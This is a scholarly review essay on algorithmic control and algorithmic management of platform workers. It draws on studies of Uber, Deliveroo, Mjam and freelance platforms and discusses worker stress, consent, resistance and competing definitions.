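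Cram, Wiener and colleagues (2022), in *Examining the Impact of Algorithmic Control on Uber Drivers' Technostress*, found that gatekeeping and guiding were each associated with more of two kinds of stress, one of them motivating. Ge (2023), in a summary for general readers, *Is algorithm control a double-edged sword?*, describes the result as "a type of love-hate relationship". Both kinds of stress were associated with drivers' intention to stay and their use of workarounds. Cram and colleagues suggest that platforms could use algorithmic control to create more of the motivating kind and gain a more committed workforce.

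They also tested the assumption that transparency softens the effects of threats, and found evidence against it. This finding is in tension with the advice that Uber disclose its criteria for deactivation. Drivers may find it no less stressful to know that an average rating below 4.6 ends their account than to suspect it, though disclosure may be worthwhile for other reasons, such as letting them contest mistakes.

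*Algorithmic Controls and their Implications for Gig Worker Well-being and Behavior*, a 2020 conference paper by the same team, had found a clearer split. Controls on who may work were associated with the harmful kind of stress, which the paper calls hindrance, while controls on how people work and what they achieve were associated with challenge. The team's 2022 article, which groups both the controls and the stress somewhat differently, did not find this split. The result is fragile because it depends so much on how researchers group the questions.

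The two stress papers and the legitimacy article all report on 621 Uber drivers in the United States, so they almost certainly draw on the same survey. They should probably count as one study in any tally of research that finds mixed feelings among drivers.

Research on companies other than Uber is less favourable to algorithmic control. Guo (2024), in *Algorithmic control and gig workers' facades of conformity*, used data from a food delivery platform in China to study why workers pretend to share a company's values. Hindrance stress helped explain the link between algorithmic control and this pretence, but challenge stress did not.

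### Four platforms compared

Surveys show how workers feel about control but reveal little about how platforms differ. Weber and colleagues compared Uber and Mjam with two websites for freelancers, Upwork and Freelancer. One team member worked for Mjam and had access to its riders' group chats. For the other three platforms, the team read the Reddit forums for freelancers and uberpeople.net, a drivers' forum with more than 175,000 members, and went through the sign-up procedures.

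| Platform | Work | Getting in | Information the controls depend on | Getting jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Rides | Basic requirements, such as a driving licence | Phone's GPS signal | Log on at any time and answer offers |
| Mjam | Food delivery | Basic requirements, such as a work permit | Phone's GPS signal | Book shifts, with the best-ranked riders first |
| Upwork | Freelance projects | Software reviews skills and experience and accepts few | Messages between freelancer and client | Bid for projects |
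| Freelancer | Freelance projects | Review of skills, with tests to verify them | Messages between freelancer and client | Bid for projects |

The two apps accept almost anyone and then control the work closely. A Mjam rider who can't restore a lost connection has to end the shift. The freelance sites are more selective. Upwork uses an algorithm to answer more than 10,000 applications a day, each within 24 hours, but gives the people it accepts more freedom. Weber and colleagues attribute the difference to skill, since freelancers' projects vary more and a good freelancer is harder to replace than a courier.

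All four platforms combine features of a market, such as changing prices, with features of a bureaucracy, such as rankings and penalties. At Mjam, riders who miss a shift without an excuse drop in the ranking that determines who books first. Weber and colleagues concluded that the usual textbook categories, in which control is one type or another, don't fit. They proposed three dimensions along which algorithmic control blends opposites.

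Allocation is about who holds control. Platforms seem to give much of it to workers, who choose when to work, and to customers, who rate them, but the apps hide details that workers need to choose well, and the platform's software decides what happens after a bad rating. Weber and colleagues call the result an "illusion of self-control". That seems too strong for freelancers, who by the researchers' own account discuss the work and the pay openly with clients, though the platform monitors the conversation.

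Formalisation is the extent to which an organisation relies on explicit rules. A platform's rules are extremely formal because a computer has to be able to follow them. But workers can't read the rules, so they experience them more like a boss's unwritten and unpredictable expectations.

Adaptiveness is the ability to adjust controls in real time. When a worker doesn't comply with the platform's requirements, the software applies penalties until they do, as with Mjam's notices about declined orders. When the worker complies, the software encourages them to do a little more. Uber drivers, for instance, have received the message "You're almost halfway there, congratulations!"

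The study describes internalised control, in which workers police themselves much as the Panopticon's inmates do. They know that rules exist but not what they are, so they assume that every decision counts and avoid anything that might count against them. One Mjam rider had worked almost every day for two weeks, with no late starts or absences, and could not understand still being in a low group. Another, who was in the same group despite taking every order, sarcastically called the app a genius.

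These messages show frustration more clearly than internalised control. A rider who takes every order to please the algorithm fits the idea, but one who jokes about it has kept some distance from it. Weber and colleagues also cite freelancers on Upwork who used a second monitor to get around its automatic screenshots, which people who had fully absorbed the surveillance would be unlikely to do. Their study makes a good case that internalised control exists, but forum posts and one colleague's experience as a rider cannot show how common it is.

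### Questionnaires for perceived control

Alizadeh, Hirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Workers' Perceptions of Algorithmic Control*, wrote questions specifically about control by algorithms. They revised the drafts with five academics and three workers, then had 98 workers rate the questions to check that they covered the right topics. The finished scale, in *Perceived Algorithmic Control* (2023), has 33 questions on seven forms of control: recommending, restricting, requiring, monitoring, rating, rewarding and sanctioning. This list is close to that of Kellogg and colleagues, with "requiring" as the main addition.

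Other teams have built scales for the broader idea of algorithmic management. *Creation of the algorithmic management questionnaire* (2024) presents 20 questions on topics including monitoring, goal setting and scheduling, tested on 1,332 gig workers. *Algorithmic management* (2025) presents 11 questions that measure how completely software has taken over directing, scheduling, monitoring and giving feedback. Because these scales differ, a finding made with one may not reappear with another. Kadolkar, Kepes and Subramony (2024) reviewed the research on gig workers and found that scholars disagree about what algorithmic management is and how to measure it.

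All of them measure what workers perceive, which suits a study of stress or fairness. They are a poor way to find out what the software does, because workers can't report rules they don't know about. The riders in Mjam's chat, for example, could have described their ranking but not how it was calculated. Company records, like those Binns and colleagues used to study Uber's pay, are better evidence of how the software works.

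Newer results also cast some doubt on the favorable findings about guiding. When the 11-question scale was tested on 1,005 German workers in platform and traditional jobs, more complete algorithmic management was linked to less autonomy, a faster pace of work and more irritation. Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026), in a working paper for the European Commission, found that software that directs tasks and sets the pace was most strongly linked to reduced discretion and more intense work. Workers exposed to several such practices tended to fare worse, and the results varied considerably between countries.

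Directing tasks and setting the pace are forms of guiding, as Wiener and colleagues use the term. The findings can still be compatible, because a driver may think the app's instructions are fair while having less say over her work. This loss of autonomy would hardly have changed the legitimacy score in the Uber survey, because autonomy contributed so little to it.

Van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025), in *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance*, surveyed 435 European online workers in three waves. Following people over time makes it easier to tell what came first than a single survey does, though it still doesn't prove causation. They studied decontextualisation, the loss of circumstances when a system turns work into data. For example, a log might show a ten-minute pause but not the broken internet connection behind it. When workers believed this was happening,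 surveillance did more damage to their trust and sense of fairness but worried them less as a threat to privacy, perhaps because data that misses so much about a person feels less intrusive.

Duggan, Gruda and Ojo inferred strain from 6,505 reviews by drivers and couriers on Glassdoor, a website where people review employers, instead of using questionnaires. The reviews can include people who have quit, whom the Uber survey missed, but they also have a selection problem because they come from people who felt strongly enough to write one.

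### Experiments with human and algorithmic monitoring

Experiments can test causes directly because the researcher decides which kind of control each participant faces. In five experiments, Raveendhran and Fast (2021) found that people were more willing to accept behaviour tracking by technology alone than by humans. Participants expected to be judged less when only technology tracked them, so they felt more autonomous.

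Other experiments have found the reverse, with people feeling less autonomous under algorithmic surveillance than under human surveillance and resisting it more. The purpose of the monitoring may explain some of the difference in results. People seem fairly comfortable with software that helps them improve, but much less comfortable with software that evaluates them automatically and gives them no chance to explain themselves. This would fit the Uber survey, in which drivers approved of feedback and disliked the checks that could end their work.

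Alizadeh's doctoral dissertation, *Algorithmic Control* (2026), includes an experiment in which 329 workers read descriptions of systems and judged their legitimacy. The systems varied in their controls, their use of data and how the organisation had set them up. The data and the organisational setting affected workers' judgements at least as much as the controls did. Two companies could therefore use the same ratings and penalties and get different reactions from their staff. However, participants were judging only descriptions and had no income at stake.

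## How far workers are controlled: autonomy, consent and resistance

Surveys and experiments show what people think of algorithmic control, but not how much of their work it governs. Some writers think it governs nearly all of it. In its strongest form, their argument runs like this:

1. The software records almost everything workers do, so it will notice if they slack off.
2. Workers can't see how it reaches its decisions, so they can't work out how little effort would keep them safe.
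3. Penalties follow at once, which leaves no time to explain or bargain.
4. Control by software is therefore new in kind and nearly complete.

Few scholars say outright that algorithmic control is a new kind of control that workers cannot resist. But Woodcock (2021), in *The Limits of Algorithmic Management*, objects to research that comes close by claiming that algorithmic control removes workers' capacity for solidarity and collective action. Whether the control is new is also a separate question from how strong it is, since a new kind of control may still be weak.

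### How new it is

Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer who founded scientific management, believed that workers deliberately worked more slowly than they could. He wanted managers to collect what workers knew about a job, break the job into steps, time each one and hand the steps back as instructions. *The Algorithmic Panopticon at Deliveroo* (Woodcock, 2020) describes something similar at a British food delivery platform. The app sent a rider to a restaurant and revealed the customer's address only after the rider had collected the food, so riders could not pick out the shorter trips.

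In other ways the app controls workers less than a factory does. An assembly line keeps workers in one spot and makes them all work at one speed, whereas a rider can choose a route and log off.

The closest precedent is the call centre. Once companies had connected telephones to computers, software could dial the next number, time every call and break, and store recordings for managers to check. In 1997 the economists Sue Fernie and David Metcalf called the result an "electronic panopticon" and wrote that it made the tyranny of the assembly line look like a "Sunday school picnic". Phil Taylor and Peter Bain replied two years later that only human supervisors could summon an employee to a coaching session or explain what was wrong with a conversation. They nevertheless thought that employers were attempting an unprecedented degree of control.

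The biggest change since then is that workers often no longer have a human supervisor. Lindsey Cameron, a management scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, told Knowledge at Wharton, her business school's online magazine, that she drove part-time for Uber for three years and never spoke to an employee. But systems differ in how far they remove people. *Algorithmic management* reports a scale with three levels: "conditional", where managers step in when the system asks them to, "high", where it runs without them, and "full", where they cannot intervene. Mjam is below the "full" level because a rider whom the app has logged out can get back to work by contacting a dispatcher.

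Removing supervisors can also weaken control. Woodcock (2022), in *Artificial intelligence at work*, notes that a call-centre manager has many options short of dismissal, such as a quiet word or extra training, whereas a delivery platform has little between bonuses and deactivation. Platforms also avoid giving direct orders, because these could make them look like employers in court.

Couriers also keep moving partly because of piece rates, which pay people for each unit of work instead of for their time and are much older than software. Woodcock thinks researchers give them too little attention. About two-fifths of British workers were on piecework at some point before 1970. Jeremy Bentham, who designed the Panopticon, recommended the Panopticon for workers paid by the hour, but thought piece rates made coercion unnecessary because people would drive themselves. If he was right, couriers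 paid by the delivery would hurry even if no algorithm monitored them.

Stark and Vanden Broeck, in *Principles of Algorithmic Management*, make the best case that there is something new about algorithmic management. They reject the popular label "digital Taylorism". Taylor treated people as machines that managers could program, they argue, while today's managers treat machines as able to learn. A factory also organised its own employees, whereas a platform organises drivers, customers and suppliers who don't belong to the firm. They find that the older style survives alongside the new one at Amazon, which uses Taylor's methods in its distribution centres and algorithmic management on its platforms. Their argument mainly shows that a company can now organise a wider range of people. It doesn't show that the company controls any of them more tightly.

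In *From Taylorism to Algorithmic Management*, Rani and Williams see more continuity, tracing many current tools back to Taylor. They studied six sectors, from car making to health care, in seven countries. They find that big data and cloud computing let firms collect far more information about each worker, but that similar technology had very different effects in different workplaces. The software alone therefore can't explain how much workers are controlled. Data protection law and collective bargaining, both common in Europe, could prevent the worst uses.

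### What Deliveroo saw, hid and punished

Woodcock's evidence on the other premises comes from London, where he began studying Deliveroo in June 2016. He recorded interviews with ten riders, took notes on fourteen roadside conversations and worked for six months with a rider who logged every step of the job under the pseudonym Facility Waters. He also helped with a union's online survey, which got 158 responses. The sample is small, and it is slanted because all ten interviewees were men in their twenties and Woodcock was volunteering for the union's campaign. It can't show how typical the riders' experiences were, but even a few cases are enough to show that control had gaps.

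The app tracked riders by GPS and timed how long they took to accept an order, reach the restaurant, reach the customer and hand over the food. It collected much less information about how well they did the work, since customers could not rate riders at the time and chose the tip when they ordered. Quality is even harder to measure in cleaning or care work, where speed is a poor guide to it. Deliveroo also had little reason to record what riders lost. One rider, Mumit, went to make a three-minute delivery and came back to find his motorbike gone. He had to bear the loss himself because he was officially self-employed.

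The premise that workers cannot see how the system decides holds up better. Every two weeks, riders learned by email whether they had met the company's standards, but not what the standards were. Fred, another rider, thought this was deliberate: "if you don't really know then you just have to keep going faster". Waters wrote that riders had superstitions about the rules but very little concrete knowledge. They did pool what they knew, both at the "zone centre" where the app sent them to wait between orders and in WhatsApp groups they joined there. The technology doesn't require secrecy, however. *The algorithmic management paradox*, a 2026 review, notes that such systems can be transparent or opaque, and that some let workers contest a decision.

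The premise that punishment would be immediate was the weakest. "There is no consequence, there is no anything," said Sam, who had missed targets at Deliveroo. Ben had heard of a three-strikes rule, but the company never applied it to him. Woodcock concludes that Deliveroo depended on an "illusion of control".

That phrase goes a little too far. Deliveroo later deactivated riders in waves, and the riders assumed it had picked the lowest performers. A threat that a company carries out only occasionally is still a threat, and the Panopticon was supposed to work the same way. Other platforms, such as Mjam, do punish repeated refusals immediately, so the premise is true of some apps and some rules.

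The strong claim also does not account for how much a worker needs the job. Deliveroo's moped drivers, mostly migrants, commonly worked eleven hours a day, six days a week or more, while many cyclists rode for a few hours at mealtimes and had other jobs. Deactivation could cost one worker an entire income and another some extra cash.

Van Doorn (2024), in *The contingencies of platform power and risk management in the gig economy*, draws on five years of research on food delivery and cleaning in Amsterdam, Berlin and New York. In general, the more people depend on a platform's pay, the more power it has over them. But dependence changes over time and involves more than money. For example, savings give a worker more independence than a partner's wages might. Van Doorn also cites the sociologists Steven Vallas and Juliet Schor, who argue that platforms deliberately give up some control, such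 as over schedules and working methods, while keeping the power to set prices and allocate jobs. On this view, a platform can be very powerful without controlling much of what a worker does from minute to minute.

### Consent and the game of "making out"

If control has so many gaps, why do people still work as hard as they do? Michael Burawoy asked this about factory workers in *Manufacturing Consent* (1979), based on his own time in an American plant. *Thinking with and beyond Michael Burawoy* (Minotakis, 2026) explains Burawoy's answer and applies it to algorithms.

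Operators in Burawoy's plant earned a bonus for output above a set standard, and they treated this as a game called "making out". Some were happy with 125% of the standard, while others were in a foul mood unless they reached 140%, a ceiling that the workers themselves enforced. Foremen often helped them make out. Burawoy thought that the game, more than the money, aligned the workers' interests with management's. To play it, they had to take the rules for granted, including the piece rate and the company's right to the profits. They competed with each other over the best machines and had less reason to quarrel with the company.

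Games don't always have this effect. Woodcock notes that piece rates in Britain, where factories had strong shop stewards, gave workers so many ways to resist that employers began replacing piece rates with other pay deals. Burawoy later admitted that he had not foreseen the attack on American unions in the 1980s, when employers went back to relying more on coercion.

Cameron has done the most to apply the idea to apps. In *Making Out While Driving* (2021), she describes two games that ride-hailing drivers play. In the relational game they try to please passengers and earn high ratings, and in the efficiency game they try to make the most money for their time. In *The Making of the Good Bad Job* (2024), she draws on seven years of research to argue that apps produce consent by offering constant but confined choices. She said in Knowledge at Wharton's *Is Algorithmic Management Too Controlling?*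 that a driver who completes a dozen rides in a shift may interact with the software more than a hundred times. Many of these interactions involve a small decision, such as whether to take a ride or move to a busier area. These choices are narrow but real, and making them gives drivers a sense of being in charge.

Cameron calls the result a "good bad job", one that people find attractive despite insecurity and poor prospects. Most app workers she talked to enjoyed the work or at least thought it better than their alternatives. Only enjoyment is good evidence that the games work, since people can take the job because the others on offer are worse, without being drawn in by them.

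Minotakis sees another difference from the factory, where Burawoy's operators knew the rates and could plan around them. Drivers and couriers have to guess at the rules, which the company may change overnight, so those who have been losing may decide that the game is rigged. Minotakis concludes that consent in app work is less secure than it looks. Secrecy about the rules may thus make workers less willing to accept control, although it is supposed to make that control complete.

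### Selling the self

Burawoy's operators could play their game without liking the company or revealing anything about themselves. Neo-normative control, by contrast, encourages workers to express their individuality in ways that serve the organisation. Some call centres invited staff to wear their own clothes and come to parties, to make a dull job with abusive customers feel fun. Cameron, Conzon and Lam, in *Selling the self* (2025), argue that platforms depend on this kind of control, which Kellogg and colleagues' review largely set aside. They describe three forms of it.

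In the first, workers present themselves as the product. Freelancers write profiles that sell their personality as well as their skills, and they can soon tell from the platform's search ranking how well this is working. The second encourages workers to merge their working and private selves. Delivery drivers bring their children along, and mothers fit small online jobs around naps and dance classes. Cameron and colleagues call the third "hyper-gamification", in which badges, rankings and challenges make work absorbing. Several Chinese delivery platforms pay riders more per order as they rise through the ranks. One Uber driver told Vasudevan and Chan (2022) that the job felt "like an addiction", because he kept accepting bonus challenges, called Quests, that weren't worth the effort.

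Cameron and colleagues argue that workers gain less from platform work than advertised. Workers learn skills, but mostly ones useful on a single app, such as predicting Uber's surges. They choose their own hours, but end up working more hours for the platform. The claim about skills seems a bit strong, since knowing how to calm a difficult passenger is useful in many jobs. The claim about time rests on individual cases, and Cameron and colleagues acknowledge that little systematic research compares platform work with the alternatives.

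It is also hard to tell how many workers believe the message. The article collects other people's studies and quotes advertisements, including Lyft's "Maybe the best boss you've ever had is you", but an advertisement only shows what a company would like drivers to think. The article also reports that the typical Uber driver leaves within six months, which suggests that any hold this kind of control has on most people doesn't last long.

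### Free hours and tight control

Field studies of freelancers and couriers have repeatedly found that workers can choose their hours but are still tightly controlled. Fanny, who worked through two freelance platforms, could log off whenever she liked but felt she had to be available around the clock. If she responded more slowly, she said, "the algorithm likes us less" and showed her to fewer clients. A digital marketing freelancer in another study said a rating of 4.2 out of 5 was "not really that bad", but that clients expected better. Susan, a delivery driver, was free to leave after sitting outside a restaurant for twenty minutes without getting an order, but then her wait would have been wasted. She wondered how the software decided who got an order.

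Deliveroo riders had a contractual right to send a substitute, but Conor, a rider, pointed out that he would have to lend the substitute his phone. Riders still liked not having a boss. Fred called the work a "reasonable shit job" because the illusion of freedom was so strong and nobody stopped riders from standing around and complaining about the company.

Some of this autonomy seems too real to call an "illusion". A parent who can stop work at three to collect a child from school has a freedom that few warehouse workers have. The platform can allow this because it doesn't need any particular person at a particular time. It needs enough people at dinner time, and it can get them by raising pay or ranking the most available workers first. The San Diego toll road works the same way. Each driver is free to stay away, and the overall flow is still quite predictable. But workers who need more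 money have less of this freedom, since the well-paid hours are often the ones when other people would rather be at home.

### Gaming, multi-apping, strikes and data requests

Kellogg and colleagues call workers' resistance to algorithmic control "algoactivism", a term that covers private tricks as well as organised campaigns and lawsuits. *Expanding the Locus of Resistance* (Cameron and Rahman, 2021) compared two platforms and found that workers have the most room to resist before they accept a job, and less once the customer is involved and can rate them.

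Gaming means using a system's own rules against it. Vasudevan and Chan describe "shuffling", a trick used at an airport where passengers have to meet their drivers in a separate waiting area. When a driver sees that a passenger has gone to the kerb by mistake, he waits four minutes before telling the passenger where to go. By the time the passenger arrives, the driver has cancelled the trip and collected a cancellation fee. The passenger bears the loss, and the company's rules don't change.

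Multi-apping, or working for rival platforms at once and taking the better offer, makes it easier for workers to refuse any one platform. In 2017 the technology news site The Information reported that Uber had run a secret programme, known internally as Hell, that tracked Lyft's drivers and identified those who also drove for Uber. Uber then steered more rides to these drivers, hoping they would abandon Lyft. They got better treatment than loyal drivers, at least for a while, but they were also surveilled more.

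The strike that Woodcock followed began in August 2016, when Deliveroo announced a new pay system. Cyclists had been earning £7 an hour plus £1 per delivery, and the company wanted to pay £3.75 per delivery with no hourly pay, according to Waters and Woodcock in Viewpoint Magazine (2017). A cyclist who made three deliveries in an hour would have earned £11.25 instead of £10, but one who made two would have earned £7.50 instead of £9, and one who had no orders would have earned nothing.

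Riders logged out of the app and protested outside Deliveroo's headquarters, and the strike lasted six days. Their status as contractors helped them, because the strict procedures that British unions must follow before employees strike did not apply to people who were officially self-employed. Deliveroo had no supervisors on the spot to persuade riders to go back to work, and it cut the new rate back to a trial in one zone. It later moved to paying only by the delivery anyway, but riders kept organising, and Woodcock and Cant trace five years of further campaigns in *Platform Worker Organising at Deliveroo in the UK*.

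Data requests use privacy law to make a company hand over its records. Woodcock doubts that these requests achieve much. When Waters tracked his own work, the results mostly confirmed what riders already knew about low pay and danger. But one rider's log can't reveal a company's pricing. Binns and colleagues needed the combined records of many Uber drivers to show that the typical driver was getting a worse deal even though the company's average share was steady. Woodcock's doubt still applies, because better information doesn't give drivers more power to set the rate.

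Cameron argues that much of workers' resistance helps the company. Drivers who decline several rides in a row to push up the surge price, or switch the app off and on to get better offers, feel that they are beating the system. But they also stay on the road, and keeping drivers online is one of the company's main aims. Resistance can also give managers a reason to watch workers more closely. Michel Anteby and Curtis Chan found this in 2018 among American airport security screeners, who tried to avoid being seen by their managers.

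This argument goes too far if it counts both obeying the app and cheating it as consent, because then nothing a driver does while logged in could be evidence against the theory. Tricks can also benefit both sides, since a driver who finds a better-paid ride earns more money even if the company gains too.

The argument doesn't cover strikes, because riders who log out stop supplying the labour the platform depends on. Woodcock observes that a platform facing a strike can do little except offer more money per delivery to those still working. Riders with no other income find that offer hardest to refuse, but they also have the most to gain if the strike succeeds.

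## How algorithmic control differs from algorithmic management

Uber's software assigns trips to drivers and closes the accounts of drivers with poor ratings. Most researchers call both practices "algorithmic management", but only the second is clearly "algorithmic control". Management is usually the wider term because, besides controlling people, managers plan, hire and make sure the right person turns up in the right place. But many writers use the two terms interchangeably, and those who separate them don't all define the difference the same way.

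### Three definitions

Lee, Kusbit, Metsky and Dabbish, researchers in human-computer interaction, introduced the term "algorithmic management" in *Working with Machines* (2015), a study of how drivers and passengers on Uber and Lyft dealt with automatic matching, surge pricing and ratings. According to *Algorithmic management*, the write-up of a 2021 panel discussion, they used the term to mean "software algorithms that assume managerial functions" and the "surrounding institutional devices that support algorithms in practice".

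The word "management" mattered because Uber and its rivals presented themselves as technology companies that merely connected two sets of entrepreneurs. The sociologist Alex Wood points out in his essay *Algorithmic management* that the new concept helped researchers show how platforms exercised managerial authority over the people using their apps.

In *Algorithmic management in a work context*, Jarrahi, Newlands and colleagues (2021) define algorithmic management as "the delegation of managerial functions to algorithms". They extend the term from platforms to ordinary employers, which already have managers and where the software usually takes over only a few of their tasks. One reason is the cost of the systems, which most firms have to buy from an outside supplier. Firms adopt them fastest where they add to managers' power, but the software can also weaken individual managers, especially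 middle managers, while strengthening management as a whole.

The European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), published a third definition a year later. In *The Algorithmic Management of Work and its Implications in Different Contexts*, Baiocco, Fernández-Macías and colleagues (2022) define algorithmic management as an organisation's use of "computer-programmed procedures for the coordination of labour input". They take their list of management functions from the French engineer Henri Fayol, who in 1916 named five: planning, staffing, commanding, coordinating and controlling. Control is therefore one of five functions, though Kellogg and colleagues would also count commanding as control, because they include direction.

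The first two definitions are based on what managers used to do, while the JRC's is based on work that somebody or something has to coordinate. The JRC's definition is therefore better suited to tasks that no manager ever performed.

### Matching and control

The usual distinction between the two terms comes from Möhlmann, Zalmanson and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Management of Work on Online Labor Platforms*. They studied how Uber drivers saw their work and interviewed the company's executives and engineers. They concluded that platforms use algorithms for matching, which brings workers and customers together and balances supply with demand, and for control, which monitors the work and steers how people do it. In this account, algorithmic control is one part of algorithmic management.

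This distinction is a sensible starting point, but the same software often does both matching and control. When Mjam lets its best-ranked riders book shifts first, it fills the shifts and rewards obedience at the same time. Matching and control are therefore better understood as two effects of a system than as two kinds of system. To find out whether matching also controls people, a researcher has to ask what determines who gets the good jobs.

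*Algorithmic management in limbo* (2025) examines a similar contrast on labour platforms, between hierarchy and control on one side and matching and autonomy on the other. Matching leaves workers autonomous only if they can turn down a job without being penalised for it later.

Möhlmann and colleagues' definition is also narrower than the JRC's. It covers the "large-scale collection and use of data on a platform" to improve "learning algorithms that carry out coordination and control functions traditionally performed by managers". Read literally, this excludes warehouses, because they are not platforms. It also excludes a fixed rule that closes any account with a rating below 4.6, because such a rule does not use a learning algorithm. Both are standard examples of algorithmic control, so under this definition algorithmic control is no longer wholly a part of algorithmic management.

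The societal sense of algorithmic control falls outside it too. A benefits agency that scores parents for fraud risk isn't managing their labour.

### Synonyms, and systems with no manager

Some writers ignore the distinction. The panel report's introduction describes algorithmic management as "systems of control", and a few pages later Möhlmann explains that control is only half of algorithmic management. WageIndicator's *Algorithmic control shapes platform work* (2026) uses "control" in its title and attributes that control to "algorithmic management systems". Mixing the terms does little harm in a news item, but it causes trouble when someone combines studies of "management", some of which measured scheduling and others surveillance.

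Definitions also differ on whether a manager can be involved. Some information systems scholars use "algorithmic management" only for software that enacts and delivers decisions without a manager, and Wiener and colleagues define "algorithmic control" similarly. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* uses a much broader definition of algorithmic management, which includes partial automation and even tools that collect data about workers without processing it.

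Almost nothing meets the strict condition if it means that no human is involved at any point. Wood, whose scale runs from "conditional" to "full" automation, thinks most real systems are conditional, with ride-hailing a rare example of the "high" level. Baiocco and colleagues doubt that even the high level exists in practice, because platforms still need people to design and repair the software and to deal with unforeseen cases. They also argued that software couldn't set strategy without human-level artificial intelligence, which they called science fiction. This argument is weaker now that AI systems can plan long pieces of work, but a company still has to decide what it wants from its staff.

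### Coordination without discipline

Butollo, Hellbach and Wotschack (2024) think researchers see too much control in algorithmic management. According to the English abstract of their article in the German journal PROKLA, *Algorithmus und Kontrolle* (*Algorithms and Control*), the concept of algorithmic management is vague, and researchers equate it with direct control of performance through detailed instructions, checks and penalties. Researchers also attribute too many changes at work to algorithms, overestimate what the software can do, and underestimate workers' power to shape it.

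The vagueness is hard to dispute. The complaint about direct control rests on a case study of food delivery, and the three researchers describe one at length in English in *Algorithmic Management in the Food-Delivery Sector* (Wotschack, Hellbach and Butollo, 2024). In 2022 and 2023, they conducted 14 interviews with 11 people connected to a large German company. Its couriers are employees and have a works council, an elected body that represents staff and has legal rights over new technology.

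The company's app assigns orders, guides couriers to the address, records their location, speed, response time and route, and marks late arrivals in red. But the researchers found no automatic penalty for being late and no messages urging couriers to hurry. Couriers don't have to complete more than two deliveries an hour, and the company limits the distance of each order. Some couriers preferred the app to a human boss watching them. The company seemed to care more about short routes and keeping couriers busy overall than about how fast any one person rode. Wotschack and colleagues conclude that scholars should use the term "algorithmic control" more carefully.

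Their evidence supports only the smaller claim that this company did not punish people automatically. The app still records what each courier does, and the company pays a bonus to those who complete enough orders in a month. Recording and rewarding are two of the six mechanisms of control in Kellogg and colleagues' review. The works council also suspected that managers used the data in appraisal talks, and the researchers could not rule this out. Management was reluctant to explain the system, so the council was, as one member put it, "poking around in the dark". For example, it considered asking for less frequent tracking but could not find out whether couriers would then get worse orders.

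Couriers had the same problem. One feared that the company kept "something like a digital profile of me" and would send unattractive orders to anyone who made mistakes or rebelled. Wotschack and colleagues accept that this uncertainty disciplines workers even if nobody in the company acts on the data. Whether this counts as control depends on whether control has to be intentional.

### Sensors in a logistics company

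A second German case raises a different problem: workers may lose out even when managers try hard not to monitor them. In *Between control and participation*, Krzywdzinski, Schneiß and Sperling (2024) studied a logistics company with more than 10,000 employees, which they call LogisticsCorp. They held 16 interviews and watched the system in use for two days.

The company's central production department thought too many decisions about work processes were based on gut feeling. It hired a software firm that fits sensors to workers and to fixed points around the site. Each sensor produces 3,000 to 4,000 data points a second, or about 100 million in eight hours. A machine-learning program sorts these into movements such as walking, bending and lifting. The software then calculates walking distances, waiting times and the share of movements that strain the body.

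After a pilot at four sites, the works council and management agreed that taking part would be voluntary, the data would be anonymous and nobody would measure workers during breaks. The software could have monitored individuals in real time, but the agreement ruled this out. Each measurement lasted two weeks, and managers promised not to cut staff. Even so, workers called themselves "lab rats". Process engineers said that workers who distrusted the measurements sometimes refused to wear the sensors, removed them from their fixed positions or deliberately worked slowly.

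The results went to the engineers, who might get 500 charts from one project. The engineers used the results to recommend shorter walking routes, new packing machines and better shelving, some of which probably made the job easier on workers' backs. They had asked workers about waiting times, faulty machines and awkward workstations before the measurements, but afterwards nobody involved the workers in working out what to change. Krzywdzinski and colleagues conclude that the system centralised knowledge and disempowered workers, although management had not set out to build a surveillance regime.

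By the workplace definition, there was hardly any algorithmic control over individual workers here, since the software did not instruct, grade or punish them. But it was certainly part of management, and it gave headquarters more power over local managers, because the best sites' figures would eventually become targets for the others. A researcher who looked only for algorithmic control would have found little wrong and missed this shift in power.

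It is less certain how much power the workers lost. LogisticsCorp had no regular workshops in which staff and managers improved the work together, so the software did not abolish any. The study can't compare the site with itself before the sensors arrived and, as it acknowledges, one case can't show how common the pattern is. The broader concern it raises is still plausible. If sensors can locate problems, companies that once had to ask workers about them may stop asking.

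### Platforms that co-opt

Stark and Vanden Broeck think researchers misunderstand algorithmic management when they treat it as the supervision of labour. They also reject the idea of "delegation", because managers never performed many of the functions that algorithms now perform, and because people and software carry out these functions together.

In their scheme, people in a hierarchy command, in a market they contract and in a network they collaborate. Platforms co-opt, which means they organise the activity of people outside the firm for the platform's purposes. A customer who clicks to buy something on a social media site also triggers an order for a component further up the supply chain, updates a profile for advertisers and tells friends about the purchase. When a farmer plants a field with a modern John Deere tractor, the company's platform collects data on the soil and the crop.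 Nobody orders the farmer to supply this data, because using the tractor generates it.

Unlike "control", co-optation explains why people take part without instructions and often without feeling managed. It also makes the concept of algorithmic management very broad, because if a music service manages its listeners by suggesting songs, little online falls outside it.

Co-optation also describes some users better than others. A farmer can probably ignore the software's advice and still sell the corn. A driver who lives on Uber fares can lose the account, which is closer to dismissal than to co-optation. Stark and Vanden Broeck accept that algorithmic management is frequently about managing labour. Whether the system co-opts or commands people therefore depends less on the technology than on what they lose by leaving.

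### Four test cases

Suppose a ride-hailing app sends every request to the nearest free driver, collects no ratings and doesn't penalise refusals. This is algorithmic management under both the JRC's definition and that of Jarrahi and colleagues, since an algorithm is doing a job that a taxi dispatcher used to do. It is hardly control, because the app only proposes a task, and a driver who ignores it loses one fare. The app would start to control drivers, without passengers noticing any difference, if it hid the destination from them or moved those who refused to the back of the queue.

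A warehouse may use scanners to time workers and a program to score them, but leave dismissals to a human supervisor. Wiener and colleagues would not call this control algorithmic, though much depends on how the supervisor uses the score. Jarrahi and colleagues describe Amazon's warehouse software as terminating slow workers itself. Briken and Taylor, in a 2018 study that Wood cites, found instead that the company's managers execute decisions "based on data analytics". The two arrangements are much the same for a worker being dismissed. But if the program flags fifty people and the supervisor keeps thirty of them after hearing about a broken conveyor, a person is making the decision and the software is supplying evidence. A company's records of how often supervisors overrule the score would show who makes the decisions better than its organisation chart would.

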